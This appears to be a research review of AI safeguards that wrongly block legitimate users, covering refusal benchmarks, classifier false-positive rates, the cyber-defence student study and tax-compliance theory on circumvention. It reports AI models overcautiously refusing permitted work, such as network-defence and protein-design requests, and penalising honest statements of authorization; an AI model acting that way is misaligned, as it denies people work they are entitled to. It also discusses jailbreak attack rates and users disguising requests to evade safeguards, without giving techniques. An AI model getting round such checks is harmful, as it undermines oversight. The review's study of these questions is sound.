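# Wrongful blocking by AI safeguards and the spread of circumvention among legitimate users

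## Safeguards, wrongful blocks and the ways users respond

Companies that offer AI systems to the public restrict them with *safeguards*, mechanisms that stop or limit help with requests judged harmful, such as requests for malware or for help with a biological weapon. Safeguards sometimes block people who are doing nothing wrong. At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, for instance, teams of students keep a computer network running while professional attackers try to break in. A student who finds something odd on a server may ask a chatbot to explain a certain persistence mechanism, a method intruders use to keep their access to a machine. Her question is allowed, and she needs the answer to remove the intruder, but the chatbot may refuse because an attacker would use the same words. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests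 from this competition, all legitimate, and found that each of three well-known models from 2024 refused some of them.

The student loses a few minutes to a single refusal. Her response to the tenth may matter more, because if users like her stop respecting the safeguard and learn to get around it, the company may find it harder to identify the users who mean harm.

### The path of a request

Large developers use several layers of safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, but a wrongful block can arise at any layer. For its Astra model, OpenAI lists trained refusals, separate classifiers and later detection work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026.

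The first layer is the model itself. Developers train it on examples until it tends to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A *refusal* is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request. Nobody specifies the exact boundary the model learns, and it can refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 340 harmless questions that contained alarming words. Examples included how to "destroy my inbox before Monday morning" and a request to translate a sentence about bomb-making into Spanish. All four models refused some of the questions.

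Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which of the students' requests the models had refused. Predictions from the overall meaning of a request scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while predictions from attack vocabulary and statements of permission scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused requests for being close in meaning to an attack, as requests about defending a network are, more than for containing forbidden words.

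The *classifier* comes next. It is a smaller automated system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff write a set of rules, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on the examples. Wrongful blocks may occur because the rules are too broad or because the classifier learns them badly. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A nurse who wants a summary of a long hospital document could therefore trigger a block because of a paragraph she has never seen.

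Some wrongful blocks at this layer are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin unusually wide for Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking the model "What is protein?" set off the biology safeguard.

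A classifier can also block a legitimate user even when it has identified the content of the request correctly. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Debugging and log analysis count as benign, and the company accepts that any block there is probably a mistake. Penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's system with the client's consent, falls into a group that Fable 5's classifiers block on purpose because they cannot check who is asking or under what authority. Anthropic would not count that block as an error, but a tester with a legitimate purpose probably would. A developer that measures errors against the classifier's intended scope will therefore find fewer wrongful blocks than its customers do. The customers' count is more relevant to a study of how people react.

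The response to a flagged request varies. Fable 5 normally uses a *fallback*, which transfers the request to a less capable model and shows the user a notice along with that model's answer. The system does not recheck the flag before the transfer, so a mistaken flag still affects the user, though less than a refusal would. Anthropic notes that the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, that the old request may trigger the safeguard again after that, and that the weaker model has its own safeguards.

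The last layer acts on accounts. Providers look for patterns across many requests and may warn, suspend or ban users. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated policy violations and for other reasons, such as sign-ups from countries it does not serve. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic passes certain thresholds of suspicious activity can temporarily lose access to the model, and the company concedes that legitimate security work may sometimes trigger this. If a business has not given each of its end users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's misread requests. A defender whose daily work repeatedly and wrongly triggers a classifier can also build up a record much like an attacker's.

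### Two errors and one threshold

A *false positive*, or *wrongful block*, is a refusal, fallback or ban applied to a request or person the policy was not meant to stop. A *false negative* is a harmful request that gets through. *Overblocking* means wrongful blocks are common enough that legitimate users encounter them regularly.

The two errors pull against each other. Suppose that a classifier gives every request a score from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and that the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. With made-up numbers, the choice might look like this:

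| Blocking begins at | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 2 |
| 60 | 80 | 8 |
| 40 | 95 | 25 |

A request that scores 85 is above all three thresholds. Lowering the threshold therefore never releases anything; it only adds requests to the blocked pile. As long as the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap, the additions come from both groups. More formally, if *S* is the score and *t* the threshold, the developer catches a share P(*S* ≥ *t* | harmful) of the misuse and wrongly blocks a share P(*S* ≥ *t* | legitimate) of everything else. Neither share can fall when *t* goes down. (How many of the *blocked* requests are harmful is a separate matter, which depends on how rare misuse is.)

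The solution is a classifier that separates the two groups better, so that it catches 95 harmful requests while wrongly blocking, say, 8 legitimate ones. With a fixed classifier, where developers can move only the threshold, stronger defence against jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a safeguard) does increase wrongful refusals. But developers can also retrain the classifier, so *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) overgeneralises when it describes a dilemma in which such defence "inevitably" has this effect.

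In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported bypass of Fable 5. The classifier blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, but the company warned that it would also flag routine coding and debugging more often. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. The company attributes the drop to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from risky ones, and it checked that the new version still generally triggers on dangerous content. But it did not report how often the new version misses dangerous requests, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

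### Five responses

A legitimate user, meaning someone whose purpose the usage policy allows, can do five things after a wrongful block.

She can accept it, by making do with the weaker answer or dropping the subject. She can try *honest rephrasing*, which means asking again with a clearer and truthful account of her purpose. She can appeal, a heading that also takes in reporting a bad block and applying for *verified access*, the looser safeguards that some providers offer to users who have shown who they are and why they need them. She can turn to *circumvention*: disguising the request, or using a tool or channel, so that the safeguard does not apply. Or she can leave for another product that she is free to use. (An employee who moves to a chatbot her employer forbids has left one company's safeguard and circumvented another's.)

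Appeals seem to be uncommon, at least against bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 and about 52,000 appeals, or roughly one for every 28 bans. About 1,700 of the appeals succeeded. The figures are little help in estimating how many bans were mistaken, because a wrongly banned user may not bother to appeal, and many rightly banned users have no reason to.

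*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest view of the other responses, drawing on 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website. About half contained some friction, defined as anything that slows the user down, including misunderstandings and factual errors as well as refusals. In 22% of the conversations with friction, users restated their request. Others changed the subject. One group of users responded to refusals with pressure, citing urgency, emotional stakes or their own authority. The data cannot show users who left the site. They may also miss some circumvention, because Anthropic had already removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total.

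*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a smaller study, describes one undergraduate who reworded a declined question and got a usable answer two turns later, and another who typed a single insult and quit. Those refusals were about ChatGPT's abilities, though, and a user told "I can't see images" may react differently from one told that her question looks dangerous.

### Why honest rephrasing is a separate response

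Honest rephrasing and circumvention can look identical, since in both cases a user is blocked, edits the message and gets an answer. They differ in whether the edit gives the safeguard better or worse information. If a nurse adds that she is asking about a patient's overdose, the system has a better basis for its decision when the patient is real and a worse one when the patient is invented. Providers themselves invite honest rephrasing. Anthropic's help page tells users whose requests are blocked that they can edit the message and retry, and it would be odd to treat following that advice as evading a safeguard.

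Research often fails to separate honest persistence from deliberate circumvention. Campbell and colleagues group rephrasing and added context under "workarounds". *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, puts people who complain that safeguards spoil the output in the same category as people who deliberately bypass them. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), queer artists whose image requests hit a moderation filter sometimes resubmitted the same words, which hides nothing, and sometimes disguised what they wanted. The study treats both as ways of evading moderation. The pressure group in the Claude.ai data has the same problem because its description does not separate users with a real deadline from users who made one up. A high figure for "bypassing" in such studies could be mostly honest persistence.

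Campbell and colleagues found that students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who did not, and a comparison on the same tasks also suggested this. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely. Users have less reason to be candid if candour makes refusals more likely. It is unclear whether this pattern still holds for the models of late 2026.

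### Fairness, legitimacy and voluntary compliance

Providers can rarely check whether a user's stated purpose is true, so usage policies depend heavily on *voluntary compliance*, which means following a rule because one accepts it rather than because one fears detection. Research on why people obey authorities links this acceptance to fairness, which takes two forms.

*Distributive fairness* concerns how fairly outcomes and burdens are shared. Campbell and colleagues make this kind of complaint when they point out that attackers can choose tools without safeguards while defenders put up with refusals. The artists also made one when they said that filters against sexual content affected queer work most.

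*Procedural fairness* concerns how fairly a decision is made, including its neutrality, the respect it shows, the explanation given and the chance to be heard. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examines comments from users of OpenAI's video generator Sora, who object on nearly all of these grounds. They complain that the system blocks things it previously allowed, that videos disappear without explanation and that they cannot appeal. The study concludes that many of them accept moderation itself but dislike its opacity. It also found that users treat the limits as puzzles to solve. Dislike of the opacity may have led to this, but comments on a platform cannot establish that it did, and some people simply enjoy puzzles.

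One kind can exist without the other. A provider could explain every block politely and hear every appeal, yet still place nearly the whole burden on virologists. Both kinds may strengthen *legitimacy*, the belief that an authority is entitled to set rules and be obeyed. A user who holds that belief may put up with a block she thinks is mistaken, much as a driver may pay an undeserved parking fine without concluding that parking rules are illegitimate.

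### The claim in four steps

The worry about overblocking assumes a series of steps, each of which could separately fail to occur. Little research on AI follows the same users through all of them.

1. *Legitimate users feel the block as unfair.* They may instead see it as a glitch, or as a reasonable price for safety. A fallback that still delivers a decent answer may hardly register.

2. *Their willingness to comply falls.* Annoyance is not enough here; the user has to become less inclined to follow the policy when nobody is checking. Formal models allow the opposite result too, since a block also reminds people that someone is watching.

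3. *Circumvention becomes habitual.* One disguised request on a bad afternoon is a long way from a routine that the user keeps up after the safeguard improves, or teaches to colleagues. Users can also arrive at this step without the first two, if circumvention is simply quicker. In that case fairer treatment would do little to stop it.

4. *Misuse becomes harder to detect.* This requires that legitimate users circumvent in numbers large enough, and in ways similar enough to those of malicious users, that the provider can no longer tell the groups apart. Users who leave weaken this link, because they take their disguised requests with them, although the provider then sees nothing of what they do elsewhere.

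## How often AI safeguards block legitimate requests

Published rates of wrongful blocking range from about one request in 2,000 to four in five. Much of the spread is because researchers measure two different things. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts, and the refusal rate depends on which prompts its designers chose. A production figure counts blocks in real traffic, which only the provider can see, and the provider decides what to publish.

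### Prompts written to look harmful

Most benchmarks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, consist of prompts that only look dangerous. XSTest, the first of them, has 250 handwritten prompts, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000. Yuan and colleagues had language models draft the prompts for their benchmark and then corrected them by hand. They also wrote harmful counterparts, often by changing the harmless prompts as little as possible. For example, a question about strangling tangled Christmas lights became one about strangling a person. The counterparts are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts. Of the four models Yuan and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 refused the fewest harmless prompts (3.9%) but also the fewest harmful ones (81%).

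Such scores are poor estimates of how often users are wrongly refused in daily use. If a model refuses 10% of these prompts, and one in a hundred real requests is of this kind, then wrongful refusals of such requests make up about 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, designed a stricter comparison. They wrote 47 groups of three prompts about computational protein design. Within a group the task stays the same and only the target changes. One group asks for a protein that binds tightly to a harmless human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on the US list of controlled agents. The researchers put every prompt to 19 models five times. Their company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, publishes the refusal rates, including these:

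| Model | Benign target | Borderline target | Dual-use target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |

The researchers use Youden's *J* to measure how well a model separates the groups. It is the model's refusal rate on dual-use targets minus its refusal rate on benign targets. Grok scores about 0.79, Opus 4.6 0.67 and Gemini 0.13. Refusing dual-use prompts raises a model's score, but these prompts also describe legitimate research, so a model with a high *J* may still wrongly block many requests.

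Claude Opus 4.7 performed clearly worse than earlier versions. Its *J* was 65% lower, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. If it still refused nearly all the dual-use prompts, the share of benign ones it refused must have risen from about a third to about three quarters. Weidener and colleagues attribute the Claude refusals mainly to Anthropic's service, where a filter can stop a request, and less to the models.

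Results for newer models vary widely with the task. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting how a program, a game or a conversation partner would respond to an action. Its 1,632 tasks test memory and consistency and are unrelated to safety. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused 41% of them, Opus 5 refused 64% and Fable 5 refused 80%. The other 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, refused essentially none. Nearly all the refusals came from Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Many of the tasks are long machine-written logs of commands and permission changes, which may look like a record of an intrusion.

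By contrast, Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 requests in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also refused none, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7%. In the system card for Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic also placed the model's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic may have tested the model without the classifiers that caused problems in *GlobeBench*.

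Even the order of the options in a prompt can affect whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5.5 was asked to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one version of the task, the model refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A user who met such a refusal would have trouble working out the rule behind it.

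### Rates in real traffic

The most detailed production figures are for Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, named after the written rules used to produce their training examples. The company uses them mainly to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the effect on legitimate users from a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic reported that this increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could have been well below 0.38 points.

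*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A *probe* that uses little compute screens all traffic based on the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The team ran this system in the background on a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%.

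The comparison is too flattering. The older number is an increase in refusals across sampled conversations, while the newer one is the share of all requests that the system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also give a production rate for their own implementation of the earlier design, and it is only 0.073%. Measured against that, the drop is just under a third. Their paper covers two intermediate designs as well. One is an "exchange" classifier, which judges each answer together with the question, and the other is a two-stage version without the probe. For each system the team paid people to look for attacks:

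| System | Production requests refused | Serious attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A serious attack here is one that drew detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. All three newer systems refused fewer requests than the earlier design and allowed fewer serious attacks per attempt, which suggests that wrongful blocks fell without weakening protection, at least for weapons. However, the evidence on protection is weaker than one might expect from so many attempts. A standard 95% interval around one success in 198,000 attempts extends to about 0.028 per thousand, above the earlier design's rate of 0.019. The team also changed the guarded model and some of the test questions between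 rounds. The final system refused more requests than either intermediate one, so wrongful blocking did not fall steadily.

Developers also partly choose the refusal rate. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the first two designs in the table, they set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Not every flag is an error, either. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, which would include any real misuse, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries.

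Outside Anthropic there is further evidence that developers can reduce one error without much increase in the other. For Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025, all at their strictest settings. One platform blocked 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts and 92% of 123 attacks. Another blocked 0.6% of the harmless prompts and 91% of the attacks. The stricter filter thus stopped about 20 times as many harmless prompts to catch two more attacks. (A third platform blocked only 0.1% of the harmless prompts, but missed nearly half the attacks.)

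Training methods also affect how often models refuse harmless requests. Safety training commonly uses example answers that open with a stock apology and then give a reason for refusing. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed the apology and kept the reason. Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 71% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test but rose from 2% to 6% on another. The researchers think the stock phrase teaches a model to associate refusal with alarming words.

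The 0.05% figure does not apply to cybersecurity, where Anthropic's newer safeguards cover much more ordinary work. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It estimated that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at that time.

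### What a low average can conceal

Suppose a provider handles a million legitimate requests and blocks 500 of them, a rate of 0.05%. Virologists sent 2,000 of the requests and had 400 blocked, a rate of 20%. Everyone else sent 998,000 and had 100 blocked, a rate of about 0.01%. At ten requests a day, a virologist would average two wrongful blocks a day, while another user would average one in nearly three years.

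The overall rate of wrongful blocks is the sum over all groups of *w* × *r*, where *w* is a group's share of requests and *r* is its own rate of wrongful blocks. A group's rate can therefore be as high as the overall rate divided by *w*. If a group sends 0.05% of requests, all of its requests could be wrongly blocked while the overall rate is 0.05%.

Real figures show a similar gap, although they come from different models and tests. The classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 flagged one request in 2,000, while Opus 4.5 refused a third of the benign protein-design prompts in *RefusalBench*. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even with both set to the same overall refusal rate. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused almost every case in a benchmark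 on diagnosing rare diseases, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none.

The rate of wrongful blocks per request understates their effect on long tasks done by AI agents, because a refusal at any step can end the whole task. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a 50-step task has about a 39% chance of failing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### The student cyber-defence competition

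The best data on refusals in a single line of work come from Campbell and colleagues' study of the student competition. They counted 291 refusals among the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

Refusal rates depended more on the task than on the model. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses in a computer's configuration before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and zero for reading logs. The high rate for hardening is surprising because it is among the most defensive kinds of security work.

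These rates are probably too high. The researchers' software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious", which a helpful explanation of malware might well contain. When three of the researchers read 200 of the answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the software counted 50%. But reducing the 12.2% in the same proportion would be wrong, because refusals were far more common in this sample than in the full set.

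Requests in which students stated their authorization, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other requests. The published percentages imply that only about 140 requests contained such a statement and that about 30 of those were refused. The comparison is correlational, and students may have mentioned their role mainly when they knew that a request sounded bad, in which case the request itself could explain the refusal. Campbell and colleagues also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a statement of authorization with attack vocabulary, but by the same arithmetic that group contained only about ten requests.

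To test whether statements of authorization cause refusals, the researchers had a language model remove them from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they resubmitted only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and some requests might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The paper does not report resubmitting the requests unchanged. In the one example it prints, the rewrite also changed the stated purpose from training a team to improving the user's own skills. The test makes a causal effect more plausible but does not establish it.

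The study used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it on current ones. *GlobeBench* suggests that wrongful blocks in cybersecurity have continued, but it did not compare users who explained themselves with users who did not.

The pattern might persist because claims of authorization may be more common in misuse than in legitimate requests. A claim multiplies the odds that a request is misuse by P(claim | misuse) / P(claim | legitimate). About 6% of the students' requests contained a claim. If 20% of attackers' requests did, a claim would more than triple the odds of misuse. It would then be reasonable for a safeguard that cannot check claims to treat requests that contain them more strictly, even though this would hurt honest users. Verified access avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a claim that anyone can type.

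Users could learn that explaining themselves truthfully makes them less likely to get an answer. A student might be refused, explain that she is defending the network, and be refused again, while a teammate who doesn't mention his role gets an answer. She may then stop mentioning hers. This deprives the safeguard of information that honest rephrasing should supply, although it is not a lie and hardly counts as circumvention. It also teaches her to choose words for their effect on the safeguard, a skill that circumvention requires. The study cannot show whether any student learned this, because it contains only single exchanges.

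### Other topics, groups and languages

Unequal exposure to wrongful blocking is best documented in security and biology, but it occurs in other areas too. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a model from Mistral attempted all of them. Programmers can also be blocked for no obvious reason. All three platforms that Unit 42 tested blocked at least one harmless request to review code, and the platform with the most wrongful blocks stopped 95 mathematics questions. Some models also refuse harmless fiction. Yuan and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL fully refused 49% of harmless role-playing prompts, such as one about a mage who kills through dreams, and DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 37%. Two other models refused fewer than 10%.

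Evidence on whether wrongful blocking varies by language is sparse. Weidener and colleagues describe a study by Pan and Xu that found that models from China refused politically sensitive requests in Chinese much more often than models from elsewhere did. They know of no equivalent study for scientific requests, so it is unclear whether a chemist who writes in Swahili is wrongly blocked more often than one who writes in English. Evidence about social groups is similarly limited. The queer artists' complaints about image filters are credible accounts of what happened to them, but they do not show whether these artists are blocked more often than others.

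The choice of product may matter as much as the user's profession. In *RefusalBench*, the provider predicted refusals of benign prompts, but the provider's region did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's models than with the others (6 to 78 times by the more cautious of the paper's two intervals). A protein designer who switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to Grok 4.20 could expect refusals of benign requests to fall from about one in three to one in thirty.

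## Why wrongful blocks could raise or lower compliance

Much of the theory about how unfair enforcement affects honest people comes from research on taxes. Like AI providers, tax offices rely on people to describe their affairs truthfully, and they sometimes penalise people who do. The theories differ on whether such mistakes make people more or less compliant.

### Tax evasion as a gamble

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled tax evasion as a choice under risk. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo later compared this choice to dividing savings between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is the safe asset because the tax on it is certain, while hidden income is risky because it escapes tax if nobody checks but brings a penalty if somebody does.

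Lancee, Rossel and Kasper (2023), in *When the agency wants too much*, use a common version of the model with these symbols:

- *I* is the taxpayer's true income, and *R* is the income she reports.
- *t* is the tax rate.
- *p* is the probability of an audit, which in the basic model always finds the true income.
- *f* is the fine multiplier. An audited taxpayer pays *f* times the tax she evaded, and *f* is greater than 1.
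- *U* is her utility, the value she places on a given amount of money.

Without an audit she keeps *X* = *I* − *tR*. With an audit she keeps *Z* = *I* − *tR* − *tf*(*I* − *R*). She chooses the *R* that gives the highest expected utility:

EU = (1 − *p*)U(*X*) + *p*U(*Z*)

Hiding one more unit of income saves *t* in tax and brings a fine of *tf* with probability *p*. Some evasion therefore pays whenever *pf* is less than 1. If the fine is twice the evaded tax, for example, some evasion pays whenever the chance of an audit is below one half. Most taxpayers in the model still would not hide everything because they are risk-averse, meaning that an extra 100 is worth more to them when they are poor than when they are rich.

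Realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone cheats. Sandmo replies that people may overestimate the risk of an audit, and that employees can hardly hide wages that their employer reports. He also adds a bad conscience to the model, which grows with the amount hidden. This "conscience tax" keeps some people honest even when cheating would pay. It affects whether a person starts to evade, but not the direction in which existing evaders respond to audits and penalties. The decision to start is the important one for legitimate users of AI, because most of them have not yet circumvented any safeguards.

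### An audit that finds too much

Lancee and colleagues extend the model to audits that go wrong. With probability *q*, an audit overestimates the taxpayer's income by a factor *α*, so that the tax office believes she earned (1 + *α*)*I*. She then keeps *Y* = *I* − *tR* − *tf*[(1 + *α*)*I* − *R*], and her expected utility becomes:

EU = (1 − *p*)U(*X*) + *p*[*q*U(*Y*) + (1 − *q*)U(*Z*)]

For example, a taxpayer who earns 25,000 and reports all of it pays 6,250 at a tax rate of 0.25. If an audit overestimates her income by half (*α* = 0.5), the tax office thinks she earned 37,500, hid 12,500 and evaded 3,125 in tax. With a fine multiplier of 2, the office fines her 6,250, so she pays twice what she owed despite reporting honestly.

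She would have done even worse by cheating. This table shows what she keeps if she reports everything and if she hides 10,000:

| | Reports 25,000 | Reports 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 18,750 | 21,250 |
| Accurate audit | 18,750 | 16,250 |
| Audit that overestimates by half | 12,500 | 10,000 |

Hiding 10,000 of income gains a taxpayer 2,500 if she isn't audited and loses her 2,500 if she is, whether or not the audit is accurate. But a mistaken audit leaves her poorer than an accurate one would, and a risk-averse person minds losing 2,500 more when she has less. The possibility of a mistake therefore gives her a stronger reason to report her income, as a kind of insurance.

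The same reasoning appears in the condition for the best *R*, where U′ is the value of one more unit of money:

(1 − *p*)U′(*X*) = *p*(*f* − 1)[*q*U′(*Y*) + (1 − *q*)U′(*Z*)]

The left side is what it costs her to report another unit if no audit comes, and the right side is what she gains if one does. Since *Y* is smaller than *Z*, U′(*Y*) is larger than U′(*Z*). A higher *q* puts more weight on the larger term, and a higher *α* makes that term larger still. Both changes increase the benefit of reporting, so she reports more. (A taxpayer who cared only about her average income would not react at all, because U′ would be the same everywhere.)

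The predicted effect can be large. Lancee and colleagues calculated how much of her income a risk-averse taxpayer would report if she faced a 40% chance of an audit and the tax rate and fine multiplier used above. She would report about 60% if audits were always accurate, 69% if one audit in ten overestimated her income by 50%, and 95% if half of audits did.

### A cost for being treated unfairly

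This prediction leaves out resentment. Lancee and colleagues add it in a second model, as a cost *B* that a taxpayer bears when an audit overestimates her income:

EU₂ = (1 − *p*)U(*X*) + *p*[*q*(U(*Y*) − U(*B*)) + (1 − *q*)U(*Z*)]

They assume that *B* rises with *R*, meaning that a false accusation hurts honest people more than cheats. Without this assumption, *B* would make taxpayers unhappier but would not change what they report, because *B* would be the same whatever they reported.

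Suppose an honest taxpayer minds a false accusation as much as losing 3,000, while a taxpayer who has hidden 10,000 doesn't mind it at all. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores risk aversion. With a 40% chance of an audit, hiding 10,000 gains 500 on average. If half of all audits overestimate income, an honest taxpayer also has a 20% chance of being falsely accused, which is equivalent to losing 600 on average. The advantage of cheating therefore rises from 500 to 1,100. Wrongful audits encourage evasion in this example, but their overall effect depends on whether resentment outweighs the insurance motive.

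The second model is therefore compatible with more compliance, less compliance or no change, so it is hard to refute without separate evidence about the size of *B*.

Both models describe a taxpayer who knows the odds of an audit and looks ahead. They are mainly about *general deterrence*, the effect of possible enforcement on everyone, including people it never reaches. *Specific deterrence* is the effect of enforcement on the later behaviour of the person who experienced it. If audits are random and the odds are known, the standard model predicts no specific deterrence, because the taxpayer learns nothing from last year's audit about this year's. The two effects can be opposite. In the experiment that Lancee and colleagues ran to test the models, the threat of unfair audits raised compliance, but experiencing one lowered it.

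### Legitimacy, trust and defiance

The psychologist Tom Tyler starts from why people obey rules when nobody is watching. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide an authority's legitimacy into people's sense of obligation to obey it and their trust in it. They hold that fair procedures build legitimacy, and they warn that threats can "crowd out" people's own motives for following rules, so an authority that relies on surveillance needs more of it over time.

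In their view, legitimacy should matter most where a rule restricts something that people do not consider wrong in itself and may benefit from. Most people would refrain from murder even if they did not respect the police. But a biologist who wants to ask about a toxin for her research sees nothing wrong with the question and has a use for the answer.

In Tyler's account, a provider can wrongly block a user and still keep her respect if it gives her a reason and a chance to object. How much that chance helps depends on why people value being heard. Early researchers assumed that people wanted a say because it would get them better outcomes. If so, an appeal that never succeeds is worthless. *Procedural Fairness and Tax Compliance* (Hartner, Rechberger and colleagues, 2008) describes later work in which a hearing has value of its own because it shows people that their group respects them.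 This effect should be strongest among people who identify with the group. Taxpayers may identify with their country, but probably few customers identify with an AI company. Fair or unfair treatment might therefore affect users' loyalty to a provider less than it affects taxpayers' loyalty to a tax office.

Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008), in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, combine deterrence and legitimacy in their "slippery slope" framework. Compliance is enforced when it comes from the authority's *power*, meaning its perceived ability to detect and punish evasion, and voluntary when it comes from *trust* that the authority works for the common good. Each matters most when the other is low and makes no difference when the other is at its maximum. For example, more audits would not change compliance among people who already trust the authority completely.

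The slope refers to a downward spiral. Once trust has fallen, taxpayers see even a routine audit as a sign of suspicion. They feel entitled to hide more, the tax office investigates them more thoroughly, and they take this as proof of unfair treatment. Kirchler and colleagues add that fines for honest mistakes can lead evaders to try harder to recover what they lost. An AI user who has given up explaining herself could enter a similar spiral if the safeguard then blocks her more often.

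But Kirchler and colleagues also describe how stronger enforcement can increase trust. Honest taxpayers may be glad that the tax office catches cheats. Similarly, a user who learns that a safeguard has stopped a real attack may accept having been wrongly blocked. Since stricter enforcement can either raise or lower trust, the framework fits almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure users' trust before a block and use that measurement to predict how they react.

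The criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed a theory in which punishment can increase offending. In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993) he called this reaction *defiance*. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, list four conditions that must all hold. The offender sees the punishment as unfair, feels that it stigmatises her, has weak ties to society, and refuses to acknowledge the shame it causes. If she sees the punishment as unfair but some of the other conditions are missing, the theory predicts a different outcome:

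| Response to an unfair punishment | Acknowledges shame | Denies shame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties to society | Less offending | No effect |
| Weak ties to society | No effect, or possibly less offending | More offending |

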